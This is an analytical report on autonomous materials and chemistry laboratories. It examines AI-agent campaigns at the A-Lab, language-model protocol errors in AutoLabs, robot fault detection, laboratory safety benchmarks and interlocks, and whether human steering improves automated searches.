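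Company laboratories run at the largest scale, but outsiders can check few of their results. The clearest case with published data is in biology, where Ginkgo Bioworks connected an OpenAI agent to its robots to search for cheaper ways of making proteins without living cells. According to Scientific American, the preprint reports more than 36,000 different reactions and a production cost 40% below a published benchmark. Ginkgo's robots pass plates of 384 small samples between instruments, a standard format in the field. Powder chemists have no equivalent, so the result shows what an agent can do with well-standardised equipment but is weak evidence about what one could do with furnaces. Lila Sciences claims to have developed an experimental cancer therapy at about 1% of the leading competitor's cost, but the magazine notes that nobody has independently confirmed this.

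### The A-Lab glovebox campaign

From 3 November to 26 December 2025, Fei and colleagues used their glovebox laboratory to search for solid electrolytes, materials that let lithium ions move through a battery without a liquid. They looked at lithium chloride spinels, which have the general formula Li₂₋ₓM₁±ᵧCl₄, where M is one or more other metals. Moisture damages many such chlorides, so the robots worked in nitrogen with less than 10 parts per million of water.

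The laboratory made 352 samples. People designed the first 77 and another 12 later, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the other 263. One agent looked for odd results, proposed an explanation and designed an experiment to test it. A second looked for patterns and applied them to new compositions. After the 289th sample, the team gave the second agent a shortlist of 40 candidates from a Bayesian optimization model.

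Some of the agents' reasoning followed good experimental practice. Replacing some iron with indium in Li₂FeCl₄ had more than doubled its conductivity. To test whether the gain came from missing lithium or from an undetected indium compound, the first agent designed Li₁.₈Fe₁.₁Cl₄, which has less lithium than Li₂FeCl₄ and no indium. Conductivity rose further, to nearly four times that of Li₂FeCl₄. The second agent then tried the same change with manganese, and conductivity rose about 31-fold from a very low starting point. Chemists had reported a similar manganese composition in 1984. Fei and colleagues call this an independent rediscovery, although a language model may have picked up the idea from the literature it was trained on.

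#### Where the time went

The robots needed about 19 minutes to weigh each sample, 20 to mix it and 37 to grind it and prepare it for diffraction. A heating cycle took 21 hours on average, including 12 at the target temperature. Two furnaces held six crucibles each, so the laboratory could heat at most 12 samples per 21 hours, or almost 14 a day. Over 53 days it could have heated about 730, roughly twice as many as it made. Fei and colleagues do not break down the difference. Repairs and waiting for measurements could have contributed, as could half-empty furnaces, since samples could share a furnace only if they needed the same heating programme.

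People covered each diffraction sample with a thin plastic film to keep out air and carried it to an instrument outside the glovebox. They also labelled the storage vials and washed the crucibles with tap water, using a steel scrubber on stubborn residue. To measure conductivity, the team pressed the powder into a pellet between two steel rods and measured its thickness with a caliper. Fei and colleagues believe that full automation is technically feasible, but they chose to combine automated and manual steps for reasons of cost, robustness and flexibility. Most of these manual jobs require physical work more than expert judgement, and a bigger budget could remove many of them.

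#### Did the success rate rise?

Fei and colleagues counted a sample as a success if its conductivity exceeded 0.05 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) and it was more than 80% spinel by weight, with no large unexplained diffraction peak. Successes rose from one in the agents' first 75 samples (1.33%) to four in their last 75 (5.33%). The researchers describe this as a roughly fourfold improvement and as evidence that the agents were concentrating on better chemistry.

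Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would divide five successes this unevenly. If the two groups had the same underlying rate, the probability that exactly k of the five would fall in the first group is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{75}{k}\binom{75}{5-k}}{\binom{150}{5}}$$

which gives P(0) = 0.029, P(1) = 0.154 and P(2) = 0.317. The groups are the same size, so the probabilities for three, four and five mirror these. The two-sided p-value adds up every split that is no more likely than the observed one:

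$$p = P(0) + P(1) + P(4) + P(5) = 2\,(0.029 + 0.154) \approx 0.37$$

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The agents may still have improved, but these counts aren't enough to establish it. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 1.33% to 5.33% would require about 315 samples in each group, and the agents designed fewer than 315 in the whole campaign. The test also assumes that samples are independent, but the agents often made several variations on one promising composition.

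No sample had a conductivity above 0.1 mS/cm before the eighth batch, and several did afterwards, which is some further evidence that the agents helped. But the highest conductivity tends to rise as a laboratory makes more samples, even if it picks them at random.

#### What people found when they rechecked the data

Dara analysed every diffraction pattern during the campaign, and the agents used its top answer. Fei and colleagues later inspected all the patterns by hand. They report that Dara identified the major phases in every pattern but made two kinds of error. In some patterns, it fitted several spinel phases to a single peak because poor sample preparation had aligned the grains, which distorted the peak heights. In others, it missed minor impurities with weak or overlapping peaks. They give no rate for either error.

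These mistakes matter because success required a spinel fraction above 80%. The agents also received the fit error and the symmetry of each phase, which Fei and colleagues think limited the effect of the mistakes.

The conductivity analysis also produced errors, and the team corrected 13 values during the campaign. For six samples, the software found no clear signal and entered a very low default value, although people could see a weak signal in the noise for most of them. The software fits each electrical measurement to a simple model circuit and flags it for human inspection if the fit error exceeds 1.0. The other seven samples had errors below this limit, but their fits made no physical sense. A low R_wp can mislead in the same way, so a second instrument adds less protection if its software also checks only goodness of fit.

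It is unclear whether the spinel or an impurity makes the most conductive samples conduct so well. One, a mixture of manganese, iron, yttrium and indium chlorides with lithium, reached 0.140 mS/cm, but the analysis found only 71% spinel. The rest was a lithium indium chloride, a type of compound already known to conduct well. The agents repeatedly tried and failed to remove such impurities without losing the conductivity, so Fei and colleagues suspect that the impurity is responsible. Yet their supplement lists a closely related sample, without iron, as 100% spinel with a conductivity of 0.119 mS/cm. Unless Dara missed an impurity in that sample, a spinel in this family can conduct almost as well by itself. An expert would want to check whether that sample is pure before attributing the conductivity to either phase.

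The laboratory couldn't test some of the agents' explanations. The agents often attributed differences in conductivity to the ordering of metal atoms, which Fei and colleagues acknowledge they had no instrument to measure directly. The laboratory also didn't measure the composition of its products. Its finding that conductivity peaks when x in the formula is 0.5 to 0.6, meaning that 25% to 30% of the lithium is missing, is based on the amounts in the recipe. Heating may have changed the composition, and lithium ions are hard to detect with X-rays because they have only two electrons.

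The submission rules also barred agents from repeating a composition at the same temperature. This is sensible for exploring quickly, but it means nobody can tell how much two batches of the same recipe differ. The team measured each pellet's conductivity twice, but that only shows how much the measurement varies, not how much the synthesis does.

### The Precursor Genome: expert review at scale

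In *The Precursor Genome*, Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) used the original A-Lab to react every possible pair of 46 common ingredients, which together contain 39 elements. They wanted to record the outcomes of these 1,035 reactions, including the failures that published papers rarely mention, so that others can train and test models for predicting reactions.

Each pair stayed at its top temperature for one hour. The team set that temperature at two-thirds of the lower melting point, in degrees Celsius, and rounded it down to the nearest hundred. Lithium carbonate, for example, melts at 720 °C, so a mixture with magnesium oxide goes to 400 °C. The short heating preserves intermediate compounds that a longer run might use up. It also means that a pair listed as "unreacted" in this dataset might still react if heated overnight.

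The 1,035 reactions produced 1,351 diffraction scans and 1,950 candidate refinements. The Dara software proposed the phases, and researchers confirmed or rejected each result. They ordered new scans where the signal was too weak and refined patterns by hand where they judged the software wrong. Two experts then independently graded the fit for each scan as excellent, good with minor discrepancies, or poor with a large missing phase or much unexplained intensity. If they disagreed, a third expert decided.

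This process is expensive. If each grade takes five minutes and the experts disagree on one scan in ten (both figures are assumptions), the work comes to

$$\frac{1{,}351 \times 2.1 \times 5}{60} \approx 236 \text{ hours}$$

or about six working weeks for one person. The diffractometer needed eight minutes per scan, or 180 hours in total. Grading the fits could therefore take longer than measuring the patterns, even before anyone refines a pattern by hand. At half an hour per grade, the total would exceed 1,400 hours.

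The expert review addresses one criticism of the 2023 A-Lab paper, which relied on automated identifications that experts later had to withdraw or reclassify. The products are also easier to identify, since most compounds made from common ingredients are probably known and have reference structures, and the dataset is not presented as containing new materials. But the reviewers mainly judged how well a structure fit a powder pattern, so agreement between two of them does not settle which structure is correct when different structures give nearly the same pattern.

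Walters and colleagues do not report how often the experts overruled Dara, which would be the most useful number for deciding whether such a review is worth the effort. Their public ledger records whether each refinement was automatic or manual and keeps every grade, so other researchers could estimate how often this happened. They could also calculate how often the two experts disagreed, which the earlier comparison of Dara with a single expert could not show. Both numbers would need careful interpretation, because the experts saw Dara's answer first and may have accepted fits they would not have chosen themselves.

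### Physical limits of automated synthesis

Robots can't handle some ingredients, and better analysis software would not solve that problem. Walters and colleagues removed six precursors because they absorbed water, posed safety problems or both: lithium acetate, ammonium sulfate, ammonium chloride, a sodium phosphate, sodium nitrate and silicon. To test sensitivity to air, they left each ingredient in an open container for 48 hours and weighed it again. Lithium hydroxide monohydrate, which they kept, gained 28.5%. One gram of the exposed powder would contain only about 0.78 grams of the original material, and a balance accurate to 0.2% would not reveal the shortage. The test was harsher than normal use, but it shows why somebody has to know how long a bottle has been open.

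A glovebox keeps moisture out, but nobody can open it during normal operation. Fei and colleagues expected that people would need to intervene, so they placed most of the equipment along the walls, within reach of the built-in gloves.

Powders also have to flow through the automatic dispensers. Several ingredients of the Precursor Genome clogged them or were otherwise unsuitable as supplied, so people milled these first, some with a mortar and pestle. The dataset has a category for samples that the robots could not handle after heating, for example because they had turned liquid or clay-like. Such a sample gives no diffraction result in the automated workflow, although the reaction may have been interesting. A chemist could chip it out of the crucible, so the missing result reflects the robots' limits as well as the chemistry.

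Furnaces limit which reactions a laboratory can test. For yttrium oxide and zirconium oxide, which melt at about 2,440 °C and 2,715 °C, the two-thirds rule gives a heating temperature of 1,600 °C, but the A-Lab could heat samples only to 1,100 °C. If a pair like this does not react, the furnace may not have been hot enough. Adding furnaces would let a laboratory run more samples at once, but each sample would still need hours of heating before software could learn from the result.

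Volatile ingredients make high temperatures risky. Many metal chlorides evaporate well before a reaction finishes, which changes the product's composition and can contaminate neighbouring samples. The vapour can also ruin the glovebox's nitrogen purifier. Fei and colleagues put metal lids on the crucibles and wrote a rule that rejected any temperature more than 200 °C above three-quarters of the ingredients' average melting point. They also limited scandium chloride, which tends to improve conductivity, to 200 milligrams per sample because it was expensive and they had little left. The two pattern-finding agents could not use scandium at all. One of the two best compositions contained it, so these supply limits may have affected the outcome as much as the agents' reasoning did.

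Liquid and solid-state synthesis also differ in purification. MINERVA and the Liverpool platform both separate the product from the rest of the mixture. The A-Lab grinds what comes out of the furnace and measures it without removing by-products. Chemists can sometimes wash out a soluble impurity, but two oxides that have grown together are very hard to separate, so chemists usually try to improve the recipe instead.

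Making larger amounts is a separate problem. Fei and colleagues worked with half a gram per sample, and PoLARIS with droplets. NC State reports that PoLARIS can switch from searching to continuous production, which avoids part of the difficulty because each droplet stays small. A larger vessel loses heat less easily because it has less surface for its volume. Going from a 10-microlitre droplet to a one-litre flask of the same shape cuts the ratio of surface to volume by a factor of about 46. A reaction that stays cool in the droplet could overheat in the flask and give a different product, so a chemist would have to check the hazards and the product again at that scale.

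## Robot faults, laboratory hazards and how they are caught

When a robot fault stops a run in a self-driving laboratory, as a jammed gripper does, someone notices and the fault mostly causes delay. Other faults let the run continue and leave plausible data. If a dispenser delivers half the intended dose, for example, the instruments still return a clean measurement, and the software records it under the wrong recipe. Swapped vials, contamination from an earlier sample or a furnace that runs 20 °C hot can have the same effect. These silent faults can misdirect the search as badly as a misidentified phase can, and better diffraction software wouldn't catch them, because the pattern does belong to the powder on the holder.

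### A hundredfold dosing error

AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, uses language models to turn a chemist's written request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (*AutoLabs*, 2026) tested it on a request for 24 battery electrolytes, each 500 microlitres and containing between 0% and 1% ethylene carbonate. The robot was to add the ethylene carbonate as a 1% stock solution in propylene carbonate, which was also the main solvent. Some of the models treated this stock as pure ethylene carbonate.

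For a vial that should contain 0.6%, the mistake works out as follows (ignoring the volume of the dissolved salt).

| | Stock solution | Extra solvent | Ethylene carbonate in the vial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 µL | 200 µL | 0.6% |
| Stock treated as pure | 3 µL | 497 µL | 0.006% |

Both vials hold 500 µL of liquid, and their weights differ by less than 0.1%. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1% ethylene carbonate raises the conductivity by 10% and the measurement error is 2%. If a laboratory runs the wrong protocol, vials meant to contain 0% to 1% ethylene carbonate contain only 0% to 0.01%. If the effect is proportional, the largest gain is 0.1%, which is too small to detect. The surrogate model then predicts that ethylene carbonate has no effect, so the software stops varying it and spends the remaining experiments on the salts. Repeating the experiments gives the same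 wrong result because the repeats use the same instructions.

The robot has also followed its instructions exactly, so a check that compares the dispensed volumes with the protocol would pass every vial. A chemist might notice how little stock had been used, since the 24 correct vials need 6 millilitres and the wrong ones need only 0.06. Panapitiya and colleagues found the mistake by comparing the protocols with ones an expert had written, which a laboratory can't do routinely for new experiments.

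Another silent error came from a tool meant to prevent arithmetic mistakes. One request used a 28% solution of ammonia in water, but the agent entered "ammonia" into a concentration calculator without the percentage and got the wrong concentration back. For that experiment, the calculated amounts were less accurate with the tools than without them.

### Overnight faults at the A-Lab

When a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty precursor supply halts work at the A-Lab at night, the robots can't always reset themselves, Scientific American reported in June 2026. A graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can then log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

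This arrangement lets one person look after a laboratory without staying in it, but the magazine gives no figure for how often remote repairs succeed. Someone could plausibly reset a robot from home, but cleaning up spilled powder probably has to wait until morning unless the laboratory has a remotely controlled arm. All the magazine's examples are faults that halt the work, and an alert can report only what a sensor or program has detected. The A-Lab team's earlier figure of faults in 3.9% of operations likewise leaves out any that nobody noticed.

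A fault can also leave an unnoticed error in the data after it has been fixed. If a robot jams while a sample is in the furnace, a mixture that should have spent four hours at 900 °C may spend nine hours there. If a student then clears the jam and restarts the robot without recording the delay, the diffraction pattern enters the database under the four-hour recipe. Whoever clears the fault needs to record the delay for every sample that was waiting. According to Scientific American, the A-Lab is installing a furnace system that will track reactions as they happen, which should make such deviations easier to see.

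### Checks for silent faults

Chemists had ways of catching silent faults long before laboratories had robots, and most of these are easy to automate.

| Fault | Why the data look normal | Useful check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispenser delivers too little | The log shows the volume commanded | Weigh the vial before and after each addition | A wrong amount in the instructions |
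| Two samples change places | Each gives a real measurement | Scan a barcode at every transfer | The wrong contents under the right label |
| Residue from an earlier sample | Extra peaks resemble a by-product | Run a blank, an empty container that goes through every step | Contamination that affects only some samples |
| Furnace temperature drifts | The controller reports the set temperature | Include a reference sample with a known result | A fault confined to another part of the furnace |

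A mass balance compares the mass that goes into a container with the mass that comes out. One gram of calcium carbonate should leave 0.56 grams of calcium oxide after heating, because the rest escapes as carbon dioxide. If 0.62 grams remain, the carbonate may not have decomposed completely, and if 0.50 grams remain, some powder has probably spilled. The laboratory has to weigh after each addition as well as at the end, because an error of 2 milligrams in a minor ingredient hardly changes the weight of a 500-milligram sample.

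Barcodes work only if something scans them at each handover. Scientific American describes modular robot carts at Ginkgo Bioworks that have built-in scanners. A scanner identifies only the container, so it cannot detect that someone filled a bottle with the wrong powder.

Limits on sensor readings catch sudden failures, such as a heater burning out or moisture entering a glovebox, but are poor at catching sensor drift. A furnace controller adds heat until its sensor shows the requested temperature. If the sensor reads 20 °C too low, the furnace runs 20 °C too hot, but the log shows the requested temperature and no alarm goes off. An independent reference, such as the melting point of gold (1,064 °C), can reveal the error. If a small gold bead melts in a furnace set to 1,050 °C, the furnace is at least 14 °C too hot at that spot.

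Repeating a sample shows how much results vary by chance, but it doesn't reveal an error that affects both runs. A repeat is much more informative if the laboratory makes it on another day, in another furnace and from freshly prepared stock. All these controls take up capacity. One blank and one reference in every load of eight crucibles would fill a quarter of the A-Lab's furnace space, so a laboratory might prefer to run them once a day and accept that a fault could affect a whole day's samples.

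### Camera inspection with LIRA

Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues added a visual check to a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool (*Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*, 2025). The robot carries racks of vials and sample plates between instruments. A badly seated plate can spoil a diffraction measurement, and a displaced rack can make an instrument's sampling needle miss the vial or break.

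LIRA first corrects the robot's position using printed markers on each workstation. After the arm puts down a rack or plate, it moves its camera overhead and takes a picture. A small vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, is given a fixed question about whether the object is in place and outputs true or false. If the output is false, the model also gives the direction of the error and whether the robot can correct it. The robot corrects a sideways shift by pushing the object slightly and checking again until the output is true, but if a rack is rotated, it pauses and requests human help.

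Zhou and colleagues trained the model on 540 images of correctly and incorrectly placed racks and plates. On the test images it reached 97.9% accuracy, averaged over placement, direction and whether the error was correctable. The same model without this training scored 42.9%, and a conventional image classifier trained on the same images scored 86.3%. In 200 further tests, the researchers displaced racks and plates by hand, and LIRA got five wrong.

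They had to introduce these errors deliberately because no placement offset occurred during normal running. In a separate trial, the robot completed 100 transfer cycles over about eight hours, with 600 pickups and insertions and no failures. This is good evidence of reliable handling, but by the statistical rule of three, it is still compatible at 95% confidence with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5%.

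The 200 tests don't show how many false alarms or missed errors a laboratory should expect. The overall accuracy combines the two, although false alarms would waste time and missed errors could damage an instrument. A laboratory with few real placement errors would see mostly false alarms. One run of the diffraction workflow has 11 inspected placements. If each inspection had a 2.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 24% of runs would contain at least one wrong verdict.

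LIRA also made the robot faster, even with the extra checking. Each position correction took 5 seconds, compared with 53 for the earlier method of touching a metal cube, and the arm's total working time fell from 1,367 to 873 seconds per run. But LIRA checks a rack's position and not its contents, so it would pass a correctly seated rack that held the wrong vials.

General-purpose models do much worse at spotting robot failures without special training. In *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of failures in chemical laboratories, four open-weight models detected failures with 47.0% to 59.5% accuracy and identified when they occurred with 5.6% to 13.8% accuracy. Two of the detection scores, 52.96% and 47.04%, add up to exactly 100%, as would happen if one model always reported a failure and the other never did, although this could be a coincidence. All four models are fairly small, so their scores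 are weak evidence about the best systems available in late 2026.

Inspecting every frame with a large model is slow. *BioMARS* (2025) describes a robot system for biology that uses a fast detector to follow the steps and sends suspicious frames to a vision-language model, which compares them with ideal images. This second model can correct the detector's false alarms, but not the faults the detector misses.

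### Checking the protocol before the robot runs it

AutoLabs looks for errors earlier, in the instructions. A supervising agent talks to the user and passes work to five other agents, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange vials, add steps such as heating, and write the final procedure. Ordinary code then converts the procedure into a file for the robot, a commercial liquid handler called Big Kahuna.

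Panapitiya and colleagues compared 20 configurations of the system and ran each one ten times. The configurations differed in whether they used one agent or several, which language models and calculation tools they had, if any, and how the system checked its own work. The five benchmark experiments ranged from eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol to a set of timed reactions on several plates. The researchers wrote a correct procedure for each experiment by hand.

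They scored the steps with F1, which is 1 when a procedure contains all the correct steps and no others. For the amounts they used a normalized error,

$$\text{nRMSE} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum (x_{\text{generated}} - x_{\text{correct}})^2}}{x_{\text{max}} - x_{\text{min}}}$$

where each x is the amount of one chemical in one vial, N is the number of such amounts, and the denominator is the range of the correct amounts. Zero is perfect.

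The choice of language model mattered most. The best configuration for amounts used o3-mini, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, for every agent and reached an nRMSE of about 0.03. Using several o3-mini agents gave 83% less error than using a single agent with GPT-4o, which lacks that training. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may well make fewer of these mistakes.

An average error (nRMSE) of 0.03 can include a serious error. If the correct amounts range from 0 to 500 µL and 99 out of 100 are exactly right, one error of 150 µL gives an nRMSE of 0.03. For a safety decision, the largest error would be more useful than the average.

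#### What self-checking changed

The researchers tried two kinds of self-check. In the guided version, the model checks the efficiency of the steps, the units, delays, plates, solvents, transfers and the format of each addition, one at a time, which improved the F1 scores. In the unguided version, the model reviews the whole procedure for any mistake, up to five times. This cut the error in amounts by 37% for the single agent without reasoning and by more than half for the other system types, but it lowered F1 because the model tended to split one addition of water into several.

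Some of the benefit of unguided checking may come from the reviewer's greater ability, since o3-mini did the reviewing even when GPT-4o had written the procedure. That suggests having a stronger model review a weaker one's work. A self-check can also miss the same problems the model missed when writing the procedure, and its only input is text, so it can't detect a blocked pipette. The guided list isn't a hazard review either. Its closest item is the solvent check, which considers whether the solvent suits the chemicals.

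The agents often omitted what the request left implicit. In the affected experiments, about half of the generated procedures left out a required step that cooled the plate to 25 °C. When the request stated the cooling step, the agents almost always included it. Giving the system three similar procedures from earlier work helped one configuration and made another worse.

A systems engineer who worked with AutoLabs improved most of the results but still missed errors. One experiment's procedure lacked stirring commands, and another's assigned the caps and stirring to the wrong plates. Capping mistakes can be dangerous. One benchmark request calls for heating strong ammonia solutions to 60 °C overnight, and the strongest of these boils below that temperature at normal pressure. A capped vial would build up pressure, and an uncapped one would release ammonia. Three data scientists and software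 engineers also tried the system. On the simpler experiments, their answers to its questions led to worse procedures than telling it to use its own judgement.

All five procedures from the engineer's sessions loaded into the robot's software and passed its simulation. The robot physically carried out two of them, the naphthalene samples and the battery electrolytes. The more hazardous reactions with ammonia and acid ran only in simulation. These results are evidence that the instructions were executable, but confirming that each vial held the right amount of each chemical would take a separate measurement.

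### Whether language models recognise hazards

LabSafety Bench is a written test of how well models understand laboratory safety. It has 765 multiple-choice questions based on US occupational safety rules and 404 scenarios in which models must identify hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action. The scenarios are harder and more useful because models must answer without a list of options.

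A model can pass such an exam and still act unsafely. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests models that interpret camera views of a laboratory and plan a robot's actions. The models' performance was an average of 32.0% lower on these safety tasks than on multiple-choice questions. They had trouble detecting transparent glassware and turning safety rules into workable plans. Chemical knowledge doesn't solve the first problem, because a model may correctly state that a flask of solvent shouldn't stand beside a hot plate but fail to detect the flask.

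*SayDo* (2026) tests whether models behave as safely when they control a simulated robot as they do in conversation. It covers six models and eleven tasks, with elementary hazards such as mixing bleach with acid, mishandling bacterial cultures and putting a flame near fabric. In some cases an operator insists on the unsafe action. The researchers report how often a model chooses safe alternatives as well as how often it acts unsafely, because otherwise a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. They warn against treating a good score as certification.

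An exam question about mixing bleach and acid names both chemicals. In a working laboratory, the bleach may have gone into a waste bottle two hours ago, and the next command may be to empty vial 12 into that bottle, with no mention that the vial contains acid. The model needs the bottle's history to recognise the danger. It also has to be right repeatedly. If a model judges 99% of hazardous recipes correctly and its errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of judging 100 in a row correctly.

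Other software monitors the room while the robots work. *Chemist Eye* uses cameras and a vision-language model to look for fires, accidents and people without protective equipment. It then alerts staff and tries to steer mobile robots away from the danger. In a laboratory with three mobile robots, it scored 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for deciding what to do. If those rates apply to successive steps, about one hazard in six would not get the right response. The system is a useful addition to smoke detectors and emergency stops, but far too unreliable to replace them.

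### Interlocks, permitted actions and approval

An interlock is a physical device that blocks a dangerous action regardless of the software's commands. A switch on a furnace door can cut the power when the door opens. A separate temperature sensor can shut the furnace down above a fixed limit even if the main sensor has failed, and a flow switch can stop a dispenser when the fume extraction stops. These devices work well because they don't depend on the software they guard. But they don't monitor the chemistry, so a furnace well below its temperature limit may still contain an explosive mixture. Somebody has to test interlocks regularly because a failed one can go unnoticed until it is needed.

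A restricted action list does a similar job in software by specifying which commands an agent may issue and the limits on each, such as a maximum volume or temperature. Listing permitted commands is safer than listing forbidden ones because the software then rejects any command nobody anticipated.

The list must be kept outside the language model. AutoLabs puts many of the robot's limits in the model's written instructions, but Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not follow them. Panapitiya told Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, that models tend to lose track of their instructions as a conversation grows, which is one reason the team divided the work among several agents. *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents* (2025) also reports that GPT-4o and at least one other model had trouble following instructions while operating a microscope.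 In AutoLabs, the model's output goes through fixed code and a human check before it reaches the robot.

Actions that are each permitted can be dangerous in combination. An agent may be allowed to dispense both bleach and acid, but putting them into one vessel releases chlorine gas. To prevent this, a guard has to record what each container holds and check every new command against that record. *LabGuard* (2026) proposes turning a laboratory's written rules into guards that act while the robot is running. Somebody still has to confirm that the software has translated the rules correctly.

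Human approval matters most where no general rule covers the chemistry. A 2010 explosion at Texas Tech University, in an ordinary laboratory with no robots, shows what can happen without it. According to R&D World, a graduate student was making nickel hydrazine perchlorate, an explosive, in about 100 times the laboratory's informal limit. The sample detonated, and he lost three fingers and suffered permanent eye damage. Investigators found that the laboratory had no written procedure for making energetic materials and no written limit on the amount.

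An automatic dispenser could have enforced the quantity limit more reliably than an informal understanding did, but someone would first have had to recognise the compound as an explosive and choose a safe amount. A self-driving laboratory could divide the work the same way by adding chemical hazards to campaign limits like those Liu and colleagues used. The software would then send any recipe back to an expert if it combines an oxidizer with a fuel, gives off a toxic gas, or heats a volatile liquid in a closed container.

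### Accidents and near misses

Published accounts of accidents in self-driving laboratories are hard to find. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* calls for safeguards against accidents, from near misses to catastrophic failures, as these laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry. The scarcity of reports is only weak evidence that the laboratories are safe, because there are few of them, many work with very small quantities, and those that have an accident may prefer not to publicize it.

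Near misses are more common than accidents and more useful for learning. UC Santa Barbara's *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting* defines a near miss as any incident that could have escalated into an accident, and lists equipment failures and unexpected reactions as examples. By that definition, some faults that self-driving laboratories treat as routine would count as near misses. For example, the A-Lab lost about 0.5% of its 2,455 samples to broken crucibles, and a safety officer would want to know how hot the crucibles were and what they contained.

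Conventional laboratories sometimes publish fuller accounts of incidents. The University of Aberdeen's *Extracts from the article in Nature Chemistry July 2023* reproduces lessons from a fire at the University of Vienna, including the need to keep an up-to-date chemical inventory in case of a serious incident. A self-driving laboratory could produce this inventory automatically if its software tracked every bottle.

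If none of the A-Lab's 2,455 samples had caused a serious accident, the rule of thumb applied to LIRA's 600 transfers would still allow a true rate of up to about one accident in 800 samples, or one every six weeks at 20 samples a day. The real risk is probably much lower, because most of these samples are small portions of fairly unreactive oxides and phosphates. That judgement depends on knowledge of the chemistry, so it would not apply to a laboratory that began working with perchlorates.

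## Whether human judgement improves an autonomous campaign

A chemist can influence an autonomous campaign by steering the search or by checking its results. Steering means deciding what the laboratory tries next, for example by narrowing the temperature range or dropping a target. Checking means deciding whether the recorded product and measurement are correct.

Steering a campaign and checking its results are different skills. Good steering finds a good material in fewer experiments, even if some labels along the way are wrong, whereas good checking catches those wrong labels and may slow the campaign down. Most controlled comparisons count experiments, so they can show whether people steer well but not whether they catch errors.

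### The Polybot advisor

In *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, Dai, Chan and colleagues (2025) used Polybot, a robotic laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, to make transistors from a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons. The robots varied the polymer's concentration, the coating temperature and speed, and the surface being coated. There were more than 4,300 possible combinations, and the campaign took 64 experiments, according to Argonne's *“AI adviser” accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials*.

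A second program, the "AI advisor", monitors the algorithm that chooses the experiments. Jie Xu, one of the study's leaders, explains in *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control*, from the University of Chicago's school of molecular engineering, that if performance declines, the advisor asks the researchers whether they want to switch strategy or change the range of conditions. Argonne describes two such decisions. When improvements tailed off, the advisor suggested a different algorithm, the researchers agreed, and the transistors got much better. The advisor's analysis also showed that coating speed contributed most to the gains, so the researchers widened the range of speeds, and the transistors improved further.

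UChicago PME reports that the polymer performed 150% better (2.5 times as well) than one made by spin-coating, the previous leading technique, in which a spinning surface spreads a liquid into a film. The figure therefore compares a new coating process, tuned over 64 experiments, with an older one, and doesn't measure what the researchers added.

The April 2025 preprint also includes a comparison run that kept the original algorithm, which is a better test of the switch, but the preprint reports no run without human input. The researchers accepted the advisor program's recommendation to switch, so the program would have made the same change if it always acted on its own advice. Widening the speed range is more likely to have been a human contribution, because somebody presumably had to judge whether the equipment could coat well at the new speeds. To measure that contribution, researchers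 could start several campaigns from the same data and let the program act on its own recommendations in half of them.

Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/AE accelerates electronic polymer discovery* credits the advisor with mitigating cognitive bias. The preprint offers this only as a hypothesis.

### How experts steer SARA-H

SARA-H, a system at Cornell University, gives the expert more to decide. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (Chang, Amsler and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A laser heats a narrow stripe of a thin film for a few milliseconds or less. The stripe is hottest at its centre, so it covers a range of temperatures. An X-ray beam then scans across it, and the CrystalShift program estimates which phases formed where. The software works through a list of candidate phases, each time looking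 for the conditions that produce the most of one phase.

Experts can change this list during the campaign. They may remove a phase because they have mapped it well enough, it looks impossible to make, or other phases interest them more. They can also correct misclassified diffraction data and limit the range of conditions, for instance after seeing where a film melts or peels off.

In a campaign on bismuth-titanium oxides, the target list had 12 phases for the first 45 experiments. The experts then removed the phases they thought this method couldn't make, ran 25 more experiments, and spent the last 50 on three phases. The average number of experiments per phase rose from about four in the first stage to about 17 in the last. The laboratory mapped the conditions that produce anatase containing bismuth. Anatase is a form of titanium dioxide useful as a photocatalyst. The laboratory also found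 evidence that bismuth makes it harder for anatase to turn into rutile, the stable form.

Chang and colleagues did not run the campaign without human steering, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Their simulations compared search strategies over 500 trials each, or 100 for the slower versions that used a whole stripe at a time. Software-guided search found the best conditions for a phase two to five times as fast as random search. The simulations did not include an expert deciding which phases to drop, though the researchers expect such a search to perform somewhere between targeting one phase throughout and cycling through all twelve.

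Dropping a phase is also risky, because the software stops searching for conditions that favour it. Chang and colleagues later rechecked every pattern and found no sign of Bi₁₂TiO₂₀, a phase they had expected. This is evidence that their method doesn't make the phase, but only under the conditions the search had visited.

In a simpler campaign on bismuth oxide, where nobody changed the list, the software needed about 50 experiments to learn the phase map, compared with more than 70 for an earlier version of SARA. The researchers attribute this improvement to diffraction data, which the earlier version did not use. Above about 700 °C the film melted and solidified with its grains aligned, so many diffraction peaks were missing and the automatic labels became less reliable. Experts identified the affected regions after the campaign, too late to influence the search.

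### Experts, algorithms and random search

The most informative comparison comes from simulated chip manufacturing. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, built a game in which players look for settings that etch a deep, narrow hole into silicon dioxide. Each recipe costs $1,000, plus $1,000 per batch. Three senior and three junior engineers played, and the best, a senior engineer, reached the target for $105,000. The researchers then ran three versions of Bayesian optimization 100 times each to see whether they could reach it for less.

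| Who chose the recipes | How often the total cost was below $105,000 |
|---|---|
| Random choice, full range | Under 0.2% (estimate) |
| Algorithm alone, full range | 0%, 2% and 11% for the three algorithms |
| Random choice, range narrowed by the expert | 13% (estimate) |
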